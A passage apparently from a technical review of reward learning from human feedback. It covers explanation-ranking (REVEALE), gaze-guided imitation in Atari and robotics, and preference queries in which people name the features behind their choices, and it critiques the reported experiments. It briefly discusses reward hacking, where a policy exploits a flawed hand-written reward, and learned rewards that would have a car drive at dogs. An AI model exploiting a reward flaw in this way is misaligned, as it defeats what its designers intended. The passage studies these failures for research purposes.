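| (−3, 0) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.85 |
| (−2, −1), intended | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
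| (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| (0, −3) | 0.29 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (+2.1, −5.1) | 0.62 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

The loss falls from (−3, 0) to the intended weights, as it should. It then keeps falling, past the tester's preferred explanation, and is lowest in the direction (0.38, −0.92), where the last row lies. A car with those weights is rewarded for continuing to drive at a human. The loss depends on the difference between the two distances, so the learner can lower it by moving away from the rejected explanation as well as by approaching the preferred one. Beyond (−1.5, −1.5), the distance to the rejected explanation grows faster than the distance to the preferred one.

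Tuning the constants does not fix this. A different α changes the values of the loss but not the direction in which it is lowest. A smaller λ does not help because the ranking loss is the same in every row, so any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of the last row. Penalising large weights or stopping training early might halt the learner partway, but neither adds any information about humans or dogs.

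The choice of distance matters. For networks, Mahmud and colleagues use the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which gives a loss of 2.23 at (−3, 0), 0.40 at the intended weights and 0.11 at (−1.5, −1.5). The loss stays at 0.11 as the line from (−3, 0) continues past (−1.5, −1.5), through (0, −3) and on to (+1.5, −4.5). Minimizing the loss therefore no longer pushes the learner past the preferred explanation, but it doesn't keep the learner there either. An oracle explanation avoids both problems, since the distance form of the loss is lowest where the learned explanation matches the intended one.

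Further rankings bring the learner back towards the intended direction. Suppose that, under the cosine version, it moves to (+2.1, −5.1) and explains itself again. The tester rejects that explanation and ranks (−1.5, −1.5) above it. The sum of the two losses is lowest near (−1.55, −1.45), where both signs are correct but the dog counts for almost as much as the human. If the next alternative happens to be (−2.2, −0.8), the tester prefers it, and the minimum of the three summed losses moves to about (−2.1, −0.9). The learner is 86 degrees from the intended direction after one answer, 17 after two and within 3 after three. The third answer helps this much partly because the alternative happened to be a good one, and the learner would have taken longer if the posterior had offered only poor ones. The second answer mattered most, and the tester could give it only because the learner had to explain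 itself again before anyone used the reward to train the car.

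## REVEALE in five test domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains, each with a deliberate gap in its training data. Either two features always occur together in the training trajectories, or an important feature never occurs. This pattern no longer holds in the test instances, so a reward function that relies on it leads to bad decisions.

WaterWorld is a grid of ground and water with a penalty for stepping into water. In training, the water always covers the same cells, so a reward function that penalises those grid positions fits the training data as well as one that penalises water. In the test grids, the water is scattered.

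DogWalk is the car example. Each state records the location and the presence of a human, a dog, a human with a dog, and harmless objects. The separate feature for a human with a dog lets a linear reward express the mistaken rule of stopping only for humans with dogs.

In LavaLand, the agent crosses a grid with several types of terrain to reach a goal. Every state includes an indicator for lava, but no training trajectory contains lava, so the indicator is always zero in training. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the training trajectories' rewards, and a large bonus for lava fits the rankings as well as a large penalty.

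AVNav is a route-planning problem. Each state is a road segment, described by the current goal, average speed, number of potholes, mobile network quality and accident history. The true reward favours a good network and penalises accidents, but in the training data, roads with a good network also tend to have many accidents. Suppose a good network adds 1 to the reward and a bad accident record subtracts 2. Roads with both have a reward of −1, which a learner can fit exactly by assigning −0.5 to each feature. It would then avoid a safe road because its network is good.

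CoinRush rewards collecting coins and avoiding enemies. Coins and enemies have fixed colours in training, so the learner may learn to value a colour, but they can have other colours in the test.

The reward is linear in WaterWorld, DogWalk and LavaLand. In AVNav and CoinRush it is nonlinear, and the learner is a four-layer neural network.

### How much data and feedback the learner received

Mahmud and colleagues ran every method with 60 random seeds and generated a new set of trajectories for each seed. They measured how often the learned reward correctly ordered 2,000 pairs of trajectories from test instances. They also computed a policy from the learned reward and scored it with the true reward. The baseline was B-REX for linear rewards and T-REX for networks, both without feedback on explanations.

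They first varied the number of training trajectories from 2 to 2,048. The baseline's accuracy on test pairs stopped improving at 128 trajectories for B-REX and at 1,024 for T-REX. All methods were nearly perfect on the training trajectories. The plateau in test accuracy was inevitable in LavaLand, because lava-free trajectories carry no information about lava, however many there are.

With the number of trajectories fixed at 128 and 1,024, the number of ranked explanations ranged from 2 to 512. Accuracy peaked at about 64 explanations for linear rewards and 256 for networks, and the main experiments used those numbers. The halving formula of Proposition 3 suggests that seven random pairs remove 99 per cent of the candidates, so it greatly underestimates how many answers the learner needs for linear rewards.

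The experiments don't test the baseline with a handful of added trajectories that break the false link, such as a few with a dog alone. Such trajectories can be hard to foresee and dangerous to record, but the comparison would have shown how many of them it takes to match 64 ranked explanations.

### Average reward

The table gives the average true reward of the policies in the test instances. The explanation columns are for ranked explanations, and the worst case is shown in brackets where it adds information beyond the average.

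| Domain | Baseline | Gradient | Saliency map | LIME | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 (−6.8) | −2.01 | −15.6 (−23.0) | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 (−7.8) | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 (−24.0) | −4.41 (−4.7) | −4.51 (−4.8) | −5.07 (−5.5) | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 (17.7) | 28.57 (17.0) | 29.34 (29.3) | 29.34 |

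Ranked gradient explanations reach the optimum in WaterWorld and LavaLand and come within 1 per cent of it in DogWalk and CoinRush. The baseline does badly in every domain. In LavaLand its average is so close to its worst case that nearly every seed must have failed in the same way.

In the linear domains, Proposition 2 guarantees a perfect score with oracle gradients. LIME and the gradient coincide there, so LIME's three ties with the gradient are not separate evidence. The ranked explanations are a more serious test because the learner receives only a judgment of which of two imperfect explanations is better. With 64 such comparisons, it did as well as with the oracle in the linear domains.

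Saliency maps are enough in WaterWorld, where the learner only has to find out which feature matters. In DogWalk they are much worse than no feedback (−15.6 against −4.19). They don't show whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, so the learner can end up with a large bonus for hitting dogs and drive at them. A baseline that gives dogs a weight near zero hits one only when it is in the way.

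This result contradicts Mahmud and colleagues' general conclusion, drawn from the ranking accuracies, that REVEALE with any form of explanation improves on the baseline. In DogWalk, that conclusion does not hold when the task is choosing trajectories rather than ranking them.

AVNav is the only domain where gradient explanations clearly fall short. Ranked gradients close 68 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the optimum, and even oracle gradients, with an average of −4.08, close only 81 per cent. More feedback of the same kind would probably not help much, since accuracy had levelled off at 256 explanations. A more likely reason for the shortfall is that each gradient describes a nonlinear reward at only one state, and all the verification states come from the training data, where good networks and accidents occur together. Gradients at those states may not match those on a safe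 road with a good network.

The sign also seems to matter less in AVNav than the paper suggests. Ranked saliency maps score only 0.10 below ranked gradients, little more than the standard error of the difference. Ranked saliency maps also do better than oracle saliency maps (−4.51 against −4.94), although an oracle's map contains more information than a ranking. Perhaps matching the oracle's absolute values kept some wrong signs from changing, but Mahmud and colleagues do not discuss this.

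They report that LIME works about as well as the gradient with oracle explanations but worse with ranked ones. They suggest this is because LIME fits its coefficients to many neighbouring states, so an error in the feedback can spread to all of them. The AVNav results are consistent with this. In CoinRush, however, LIME with ranked explanations reaches the optimum in every run, while the gradient does not. The difference is small, and if the worst case of 17.7 is a single seed, that seed accounts for more than four-fifths of it. (One such seed among 60 would also give a standard error of about 0.19, whereas the paper lists 0.00.) The experiments include only two nonlinear domains, and their results are opposite, so they do not settle whether LIME is a poor choice for ranked feedback.

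Mahmud and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond average reward. In the first, they counted how often the policies avoided water, lava, and humans or dogs. Gradient and LIME explanations gave safer trajectories in WaterWorld and LavaLand, but in DogWalk, with ranked feedback, the policies still met risks 11 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with a large penalty per encounter and an average reward only 0.01 below the optimum, unless even the optimal policy cannot avoid every encounter. Saliency maps produced a safe policy only in WaterWorld, and the baseline produced none. In the second test, they split unseen states into those above and below the median true reward and compared their ranks under the learned reward. The baseline often ranked these states too high or too low, and REVEALE did so much less.

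### The earlier workshop results

The workshop paper by Mahmud and colleagues uses the same five domain names, number of seeds and kinds of explanation, but many of its numbers differ. It uses 256 training trajectories in the linear domains instead of 128, and it has no tests of risk avoidance or unseen states. Some of the domains also differ. The workshop version of AVNav has the length of the road segment as a feature instead of the current goal, and its optimum is −24.00, so raw rewards from the two versions are not comparable. The next table therefore gives the share of the gap between baseline and optimum that each kind of ranked explanation closed.

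| Ranked explanation | AVNav, workshop | AVNav, conference | CoinRush, workshop | CoinRush, conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 58% | 68% | 100% | 99% |
| Saliency map | 50% | 65% | 100% | 97% |
| LIME | 2% | 43% | −76% | 100% |

LIME's results change most between the workshop and conference papers. In the workshop version of CoinRush, LIME averaged 32.00 and the baseline 33.30, although with standard errors of 0.93 and 0.73 the difference could be due to chance. Ranked LIME also did worse than ranked gradients in both nonlinear domains in the workshop paper, which fits the general account of LIME. Mahmud and colleagues kept that account almost word for word in the conference paper, where the CoinRush results no longer support it.

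The CoinRush baseline changed even more, from 95 per cent of the optimum to zero in every run. Both papers describe the same false link between colour and value, and the conference paper gives no reason for the difference. The benefit of explanations in CoinRush therefore depends on details of the domain unrelated to them.

By contrast, saliency maps fail in DogWalk in both versions (−13.50 against a baseline of −6.10 in the workshop paper). In LavaLand, their average in the workshop paper was −5.50, exactly halfway between the worst case of −8.5 and the optimum of −2.50. The standard error is close to what 60 coin tosses to decide the sign of the lava weight would give. The conference paper reports the same average with no spread, again without comment.

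### What the experiments assume about the tester

Every domain describes its states with a short list of features that a person can name. Choosing those features is much of the difficult work, and it is done before the learner starts. The LavaLand agent has a lava sensor even though its data contain no lava, and a single feature, "harmless objects", already covers both leaves and plastic bags. If the learner had only camera images, it would have no lava weight for the tester to object to.

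The feedback is also always correct. Mahmud and colleagues describe a human tester but report no human participants, and the quantity of feedback suggests that a program supplied it. One kind of explanation in one linear domain took 3,840 judgements (60 seeds with 64 rankings each), and the networks needed four times as many. Neither paper varies the tester's error rate. This matters most for linear rewards, where a single wrong ranking can permanently rule out the intended reward. A person who ranks 98 per cent of pairs correctly has about a 27 per cent chance of getting all 64 right.

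The experiments also don't measure verification separately. They measure how good the reward is after a fixed amount of feedback, but not how often a tester would have approved a bad reward function or rejected a good one. For someone deciding whether to let a car drive, that error rate would be at least as useful as the average reward.

### Later work on REVEALE

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, who created REVEALE, presented it again in 2024 as a case study in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, without new experiments. They named three tasks for future work: explanations in natural language, more informative examples so that verification needs fewer tests, and formal guarantees that account for the judge's accuracy.

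*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) took up the first task. Like REVEALE, it combines two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, but it uses sentences instead of feature attributions. A language model turns an instruction, such as a request for a safe and scenic route, into proposed weights for named concepts. The posterior gives higher probability to reward functions that are close to those weights and fit the ranked trajectories.

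In a simulated household, after five pieces of feedback, MAPLE with a small Mistral model predicted 92 per cent of unseen preferences correctly, against 82 per cent for B-REX. The extra cost of its policies over the best possible was 0.67, against 1.40 for B-REX. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE's accuracy was 83 per cent, about the same as B-REX's, but the extra cost was 3.90 because the model had inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. Saliency maps in DogWalk also produced respectable ranking accuracy but a much worse policy.

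The comparison somewhat favours MAPLE because B-REX is not given the instruction, and there is no comparison with REVEALE itself. The people were simulated, with instructions drawn from two sets of 50 templates, and the researchers left user studies to future work. In a route-planning task, the simulated person could answer about 64 per cent of all comparisons but only 43 per cent of those the learner chose as most informative. The simulation made a comparison unanswerable when the two most important concepts were too close in both trajectories. A tester ranking explanations for REVEALE may have the same trouble when choosing between two similar attributions.

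*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose both the state to ask about and the format of the feedback, taking into account how much effort each format takes and how likely the person is to answer. In REVEALE, the verification states are random or chosen by the tester, so this method could help select them, but it was also evaluated in simulation.

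Other researchers have cited REVEALE mainly to explain why they take a different approach. *Tell my why*, a 2024 workshop submission, argues that the method works only where people understand the individual features, and asks them to mark moments in a trajectory instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, list the need for feature attributions among the restrictive assumptions that their test environments do not meet. Their method trains a policy on a hand-written reward, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to the reward. The flaw shows up when the policy exploits it, so nobody has to read feature attributions. But this requires running the flawed policy first, and REVEALE was designed to find the error before that happens.

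None of this work repeats the five experiments or tests REVEALE with people, and no other study appears to. The closest user studies test different methods. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had twelve participants, and Merker and colleagues ran a study in which people answered ten preference questions for each of two tasks. In both, the robot's explanations guide people in teaching it. It is still unknown whether a person looking at REVEALE's attributions would notice that the dog has a weight of zero.

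## Human gaze as a signal of what matters in Atari games

REVEALE needs a short list of named features and a tester who will judge explanations of them. An Atari game offers only the pixels on the screen, and a player has no time to comment on them mid-game. But players look at only some parts of the screen, and an eye tracker can record which ones with no extra effort from the player. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang, Short and Niekum, 2020) used such recordings to guide three imitation methods, including T-REX.

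The recordings come from Atari-HEAD, a public data set of four people playing 20 games. The game pauses at every frame until the player presses a key, so the player has time to look at everything relevant to the next move. For each game, Saran and Short trained a network to predict the player's gaze from the screen, and used its predictions in place of the raw recordings. For each frame, the network produces a heatmap of the predicted share of the player's gaze on each part of the screen.

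### The coverage-based gaze loss

T-REX's reward network processes the screen with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. The last of these layers produces 16 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, called activations, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the screen. Saran and Short merge the 16 grids into one, enlarge it to match the heatmap, and use a softmax to turn the activations $f_i$ into positive shares that sum to 1:

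$$f'_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k)}$$

The coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) compares these shares with the heatmap $g$:

$$\mathrm{CGL}(g, f') = \sum_i g_i \log \frac{g_i + \epsilon}{f'_i + \epsilon}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, with a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. A region adds a lot to the loss if the player looked at it often and the network gives it a small share. For a pair of snippets $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the combined objective is

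$$L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\, L_D(\theta) + \alpha \left[\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \mathrm{CGL}(s) + \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \mathrm{CGL}(s)\right]$$

where $L_D$ is the ranking loss. With α = 0 the method reduces to T-REX. The network needs the heatmaps only during training.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and Saran and Short put the gaze first, intending to penalise only the neglect of regions that the player looked at. They concluded that the regions a player looks at matter, but that other regions may also matter. People can keep track of things they are not looking at, for example by remembering where they were. Saran and Short also compared the players' gaze with the attention of well-trained game-playing agents in six games. The agents covered the regions that players of the same game looked at better than agents trained on other games did, but in Breakout the agent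 also attended to regions that the player ignored.

### A heatmap with four cells

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose the screen has just four cells, for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score, and the player's gaze is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). The table shows the loss for five possible networks, along with the loss if the two distributions were swapped.

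| Network's shares (ball, paddle, bricks, score) | Gaze loss | With the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) | 2.06 | 17.7 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.89 | 17.1 |
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.69 | 17.3 |
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 | 17.0 |
| (0.80, 0.20, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the ball, which gets too little activation, adds 0.8 × log(0.8/0.05) = 2.22 to the gaze loss, and the paddle, which gets more than its share, subtracts 0.16. The reversed order penalizes any activation outside the player's gaze so heavily that it barely distinguishes a network with too little activation on the ball from one with 0.40 there. The third and fourth rows have the same gaze loss because the loss doesn't depend on how the network divides its activation among cells the player did not look at.

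But the loss also indirectly penalizes activations where the player did not look, although Saran and Short write that these carry no penalty. The shares sum to 1, so any share the bricks receive reduces what is left for the ball and the paddle. The network in the third row covers the ball and the paddle in the right proportion but still has a loss of 0.69, which it can eliminate only by shifting the bricks' share to them. Ignoring ε, the derivative of the loss with respect to $f_i$ is $f'_i - g_i$, so in the third row training pushes the bricks down (0.49) harder than it pushes the ball up (0.40). The ranking loss can keep the bricks active if they help to order the snippets and α is small. A loss that scored each cell separately, without the softmax, could avoid penalizing the bricks.

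### Where the average gain of 390 per cent comes from

Saran and Short gave T-REX either 30 or 300 minutes of play per game and ranked the snippets by game score. Thirty minutes is two recordings, so every pair with one snippet from each repeats the same comparison, and any feature that distinguishes the better recording from the worse one fits the data. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and averaged its game score over 30 episodes.

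Gaze raised the score in 15 of the 20 games with either 30 or 300 minutes of data. The average gain was 390 per cent with 30 minutes and 374 per cent with 300, but the standard errors were more than 200 percentage points.

| Game | T-REX, 30 min | With gaze | T-REX, 300 min | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1 | 37 | 23 | 208 |
| Asterix | 5,023 | 66,445 | 15,232 | 17,073 |
| Breakout | 46 | 387 | 53 | 438 |
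| Demon Attack | 3,846 | 6,767 | 463 | 17,589 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 759 | 0 | 729 |
| Phoenix | 304 | 503 | 4,322 | 2,124 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 967 | 577 | 314 | 527 |

Frostbite alone accounts for more than half of the 390 per cent average gain. Its gain of 3,567 per cent is a rise from 1 point to 37. Behavioural cloning, which copies the player's actions, scores 1,628 in the same game without gaze and with half the data. The median gain is 71 per cent. With 300 minutes of data, the median is 36 per cent, and Demon Attack accounts for more than half of the average, largely because plain T-REX did far worse in that game than it had with a tenth of the data. However, both averages leave out four games, including Seaquest, because T-REX scored zero in them, which makes a percentage gain undefined.

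Some of these numbers are probably noise. In Asterix, the score with gaze fell by three-quarters when the learner received ten times as much data. The standard errors for each game come from 30 episodes of one finished policy, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Saran and Short also picked α from nine values, while plain T-REX has no equivalent constant. The gains in Breakout and Seaquest are the most convincing, since they are large and nearly the same with both amounts of data.

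### Motion maps and a false cue

Eyes tend to follow moving objects, so a map of on-screen motion might work as well as gaze. Saran and Short tested this with behavioural cloning from observation rather than T-REX. This method infers the player's actions from the images and then copies them. With 300 minutes of play, the average gain was 344 per cent with gaze heatmaps and 213 per cent with motion maps. The whole difference comes from Centipede, since gaze and motion each average 108 per cent in the other 16 games with percentages for both. In Ms. Pac-Man and Name This Game, the two versions have identical scores that never vary between episodes, which suggests that both policies learned the same crude behaviour.

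The causal-confusion test used ordinary behavioural cloning with 15 minutes of play. Saran and Short printed the player's previous action on each frame. Players often repeat an action, so a network can predict the next one from the text, but such a network plays badly. The text lowered behavioural cloning's score by 48 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent when the gaze loss was added. On the marked frames, the gaze loss improved the score by an average of 571 per cent, mostly because of Hero, where the score rose from 110 to 10,038. Without Hero, the average improvement was 100 per cent.

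Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) later retested the coverage-based loss in *GABRIL* and found almost no benefit. They recorded 1,160 minutes of new play in 15 games and trained eight models for each game and method. The loss improved behavioural cloning by 1.4 per cent on ordinary frames and 0.8 per cent on frames marked with the previous action. Hero is not among their games, but the discrepancy remains in the ten games for which both studies give a percentage on marked frames. In those games, Saran and Short's gains average 136 per cent, while none in the retest exceeds 3 per cent. The data may be part of the reason, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected their own after finding that behavioural cloning did poorly on Atari-HEAD. They did not retest T-REX.

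### What gaze leaves undetermined

Gaze does not show whether the player likes what they are looking at. The reward network's final layers turn the activations into a single number. Multiplying the last set of weights by −1 would change the sign of every reward but leave the gaze loss unchanged. If the final layers gave the ball's activations no weight, the reward would not depend on the ball, but the gaze loss would still be perfect.

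Merging the 16 grids may open another loophole. Saran and Short merge them with a filter, and they state that their method adds no learnable parameters. But if training could adjust that filter, the network might lower the gaze loss by changing the filter, without changing its reward.

To find which parts of a frame a network's output depends on, researchers blurred small areas and measured how much the output changed. In a Breakout frame, the network trained with gaze responded to the ball, while plain T-REX did not. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame where the player had watched two regions, the network trained with gaze did not respond to both.

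The ranking loss, not gaze, has to supply the sign of each weight, but it cannot do so in the self-driving car example. A driver who stops for a human with a dog probably looks at both. This is evidence against the weights (−3, 0), which ignore the dog, but not against (−5, +2), which reward driving at it. Gaze also shows where someone is looking, but not which property of the object matters. When Hwang and colleagues' robot arm has to choose the larger cube and that cube is always red, looking at the cube doesn't show whether size or colour matters.

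The coverage-based loss also does not use gaze to estimate how much an object matters, which Saran, Thomaz and colleagues had tried earlier in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019). They asked people to place a ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate were side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot and the demonstration fitted two rewards. People looked longer at the object named in their instruction, so Saran and colleagues gave Bayesian IRL a prior against rewards that put less weight on the object people looked at longer. With five video demonstrations, this prior cut the loss from following the learned reward by an average of 67 per cent when the bowl and plate were moved to new positions.

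The prior rests on the assumption that the longer people look at something, the larger its weight. That is plausible for a ladle and a bowl, but a driver may watch a dog for a long time because it is unpredictable. Even if the assumption held for the car, a longer look at the human would be evidence only against weights such as (−1, −2), which give the dog more weight than the human. It would not count against (−3, 0), which also gives the human more weight.

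### Gaze losses since 2025

GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method, penalises the squared difference between the gaze map and the activation map, so it explicitly lowers activation where the player did not look. Its gaze maps also include gaze from neighbouring frames. It improved behavioural cloning by 13.0 per cent on ordinary frames and 27.1 per cent on marked ones, and by about 8 per cent in a driving simulator. The argument for it depends on false cues not attracting the expert's gaze, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that experts can be distracted. That assumption is reasonable for text in a corner of the screen, but not for the car's recordings, where the misleading feature is a human in the road, whom every driver watches.

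Robotics researchers have applied the KL divergence, with its arguments in the same order as in Saran and Short, to the attention weights of models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used predicted gaze and raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 82.0 to 90.8 per cent. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used gaze recorded from 20 people as they operated a real robot. Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, success rose from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent.

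GazeAct also has better controls than the motion maps. On six of the tasks, the robot succeeded 59.5 per cent of the time without a gaze loss and 73.5 per cent with real gaze. Success fell to 49.5 per cent with a target that spread attention evenly over the image, and to 55.5 per cent with one that concentrated attention in the centre. Gaze predicted by a ready-made model raised success to 67.2 per cent, so a little over half of the gain did not require an eye tracker.

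In both robot studies the loss helped only when its weight was very small. Multiplying the best weight by ten removed the gain, and the largest weight cut the success rate of Pani and Yang's model to 41.6 per cent, half its rate without gaze. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that answers questions about images. Training on raw gaze recordings made the model's gaze more like a human's but its answers worse.

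These models learn actions, not rewards. Recent work on rewards uses gaze as an additional input. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a language reward model an estimate of how long a reader would spend on each word. They spread each word's time over its neighbours because readers also take in the text around the point they are looking at. On one set of chatbot answers, spreading the times raised accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred from 69.2 to 74.8 per cent. The comparison model already had the reading times, so this increase does not measure the benefit of gaze itself. Lee and colleagues kept the usual preference loss, which does not penalise a reward model for ignoring a word that readers dwell on. Another network predicts the reading times from the text alone, so they do not record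 where the person who chose the answer looked.

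## Reasons given with a preference: named features and marked steps

An eye tracker shows that a driver looked at the human and the dog, but not which of them made the driver stop. The driver could state the reason, and several methods ask people to do this when they compare two trajectories, for example by naming a feature or marking the moments that mattered. Unlike REVEALE's tester, who judges the learner's explanations, these people give their reasons without being shown a machine explanation.

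### Naming the feature that decided the comparison

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, wanted to learn how passengers would like a self-driving car to drive. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane. The learner shows two trajectories in the same traffic scene and asks which one the person prefers, and then which feature is most responsible for the difference. The first answer enters the posterior through the Bradley-Terry model. The second has a likelihood of its own:

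$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\beta\, w_i\, |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|\right)}$$

$\Phi_f(A)$ is the total of feature $f$ over trajectory $A$, and $w_f$ is the feature's weight. People are likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories. The learner treats the two answers as independent and multiplies their likelihoods, so someone who picks the wrong trajectory can still give useful information about the feature.

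The formula takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight, so people would be least likely to name a feature with a large negative weight. The formula makes sense only if the features count things that people want. For the car, let the features be "stops for a human" and "stops for a dog". The intended weights become (2, 1), and the three wrong candidates become (3, 0), (5, −2) and (2, −1). The table gives the probability of each answer, with β = 1, after the driver has chosen stopping for a human with a dog over driving on.

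| Weights (human, dog) | Driver names the human | Driver names the dog |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), intended | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (5, −2) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| (2, −1) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The natural answer, "the human", makes all three wrong candidates more probable relative to the intended weights. The occasional answer "the dog" helps the learner, so the method depends on people being inconsistent in the way the formula assumes. If the driver names the dog in three out of ten such comparisons, the intended weights are 29 times as likely as (3, 0). A driver who always names the more important reason never mentions the dog, and after ten answers (3, 0) is 14 times as likely as the intended weights.

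Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users with 20 sets of true weights. With up to 40 queries, the learner that also asked about features assigned more probability to the true weights and drove closer to optimally than the one that did not, whether the answers were error-free or realistically noisy. Letting the simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question helped further, in one example raising the probability of weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner accounted for such replies in choosing its queries, that probability fell to 0.23, which surprised the researchers.

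Ten students then each answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without. When they compared the trajectories that the two learned rewards produced in new traffic scenes, they preferred the one from the reward learned with feature answers 74 per cent of the time. They rated the feature question 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness. However, the comparison held the number of queries equal, but not the time students spent answering them.

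A pilot study had already found, unexpectedly, that people compared trajectories more reliably when they also named a feature. The estimated β for the comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If two trajectories' rewards differ by 1, these values mean choosing the better one 83 per cent and 99.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Naming a reason may make people think harder. The learner may also pick pairs that differ in only a few features, to get clear answers about them, and such pairs are easier to compare.

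### What a reason is worth in bits

A preference between two trajectories carries at most 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Hwang and colleagues give this limit as a reason for collecting explanations. Naming one of $k$ features adds at most $\log_2 k$ bits. With seven features, that is about 2.8 bits, so one of Basu and colleagues' queries could yield up to about 3.8 bits in total.

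Mistakes reduce these amounts. If people get 10 per cent of comparisons wrong, a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits. If they name the right feature 80 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other six, the name carries up to 1.57 bits. Someone who names the right feature only half the time still provides 0.51 bits, about as much as the comparison. At 80 per cent accuracy the full query provides 2.1 bits, so asking for the feature yields more information per unit of time as long as the full query takes less than about four times as long as the comparison alone.

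The learner reaches these upper limits only if it has no idea which answer to expect. Suppose it considers (2, 1) and (3, 0) equally likely. The preference for stopping then carries no information about which is right, and the named feature carries 0.07 bits, far below the limit of 1 bit for two features. By the same calculation, a comparison involving a dog alone carries only 0.04 bits. So if the driver's answers vary as the formula says, asking for a reason in a familiar scene yields slightly more information than a bare comparison in the missing one.

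### Drawing conclusions from what people leave out

Somebody who explains a choice by one feature also suggests that the others did not matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this in a task where people choose mushrooms by six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They ask for three things: which mushroom the person prefers, which mushroom is better on each feature, and a description of the features that mattered. The loss for the first two is

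$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\, L_D(\theta) + \beta\, L_F(\theta)$$

$L_D$ is the ranking loss for whole mushrooms. $L_F$ applies the same loss to each feature separately, comparing, for instance, the reward for one mushroom's colour with the reward for the other's. Here β only sets the balance between the two terms, and 0.5 worked best. The loss requires a reward that splits into one part per feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences do not split this way. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or size in themselves.

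The learner can use the description to create extra training data. It can swap the two mushrooms' values for any features the person did not mention and keep the preference the same. If the description names one of six features, the other five can be swapped in 31 combinations, so a single answer yields up to 32 training pairs, including the original.

This inference is risky for the car. Suppose the driver prefers stopping for a human with a dog and explains, "because of the human". The learner swaps the dog's value and concludes that stopping for the human while driving at the dog is better than the reverse. That is true under the intended weights, but training on it pushes the dog's weight toward zero. With weights written as (human, dog), the ranking loss for the original and swapped pairs together is 0.36 at (2, 1), 0.25 at (2, 0) and 0.10 at (3, 0). For any given weight on the human,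 the loss is lowest when the dog's weight is zero, so the learner learns to ignore dogs because the driver didn't mention the dog. The separate question about each feature can correct this. If the driver answers that stopping for the dog is better, that adds 0.69 to the loss at a dog weight of 0 and 0.31 at a weight of 1.

In simulations where a program gave error-free answers, the learner that used both feature comparisons and swapped pairs needed the fewest examples. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. This is expected, because a feature that goes unmentioned then nearly always has no weight. Peng and colleagues also used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features (a relevance mask,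 which the later method Masked IRL also uses). The learner again did better than with comparisons alone.

A study with 36 people, twelve for each type of query, measured how much time and effort the queries took. People who compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer than those who only compared whole mushrooms, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group in time, difficulty or frustration. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions feel more natural. But the people who wrote descriptions also had to answer all the feature questions, so they had more to do than the feature-by-feature group, which did take longer than the comparison-only group. Differences between such small groups of people may explain this better than the descriptions do.

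The participants also reported reasons they had been given rather than their own. They received a reward function, learned to calculate a mushroom's score from it, and answered accordingly. The study shows that people can pass on such reasons, which is easier than working out why they prefer one style of driving to another.

### Making the preference depend on the stated reason

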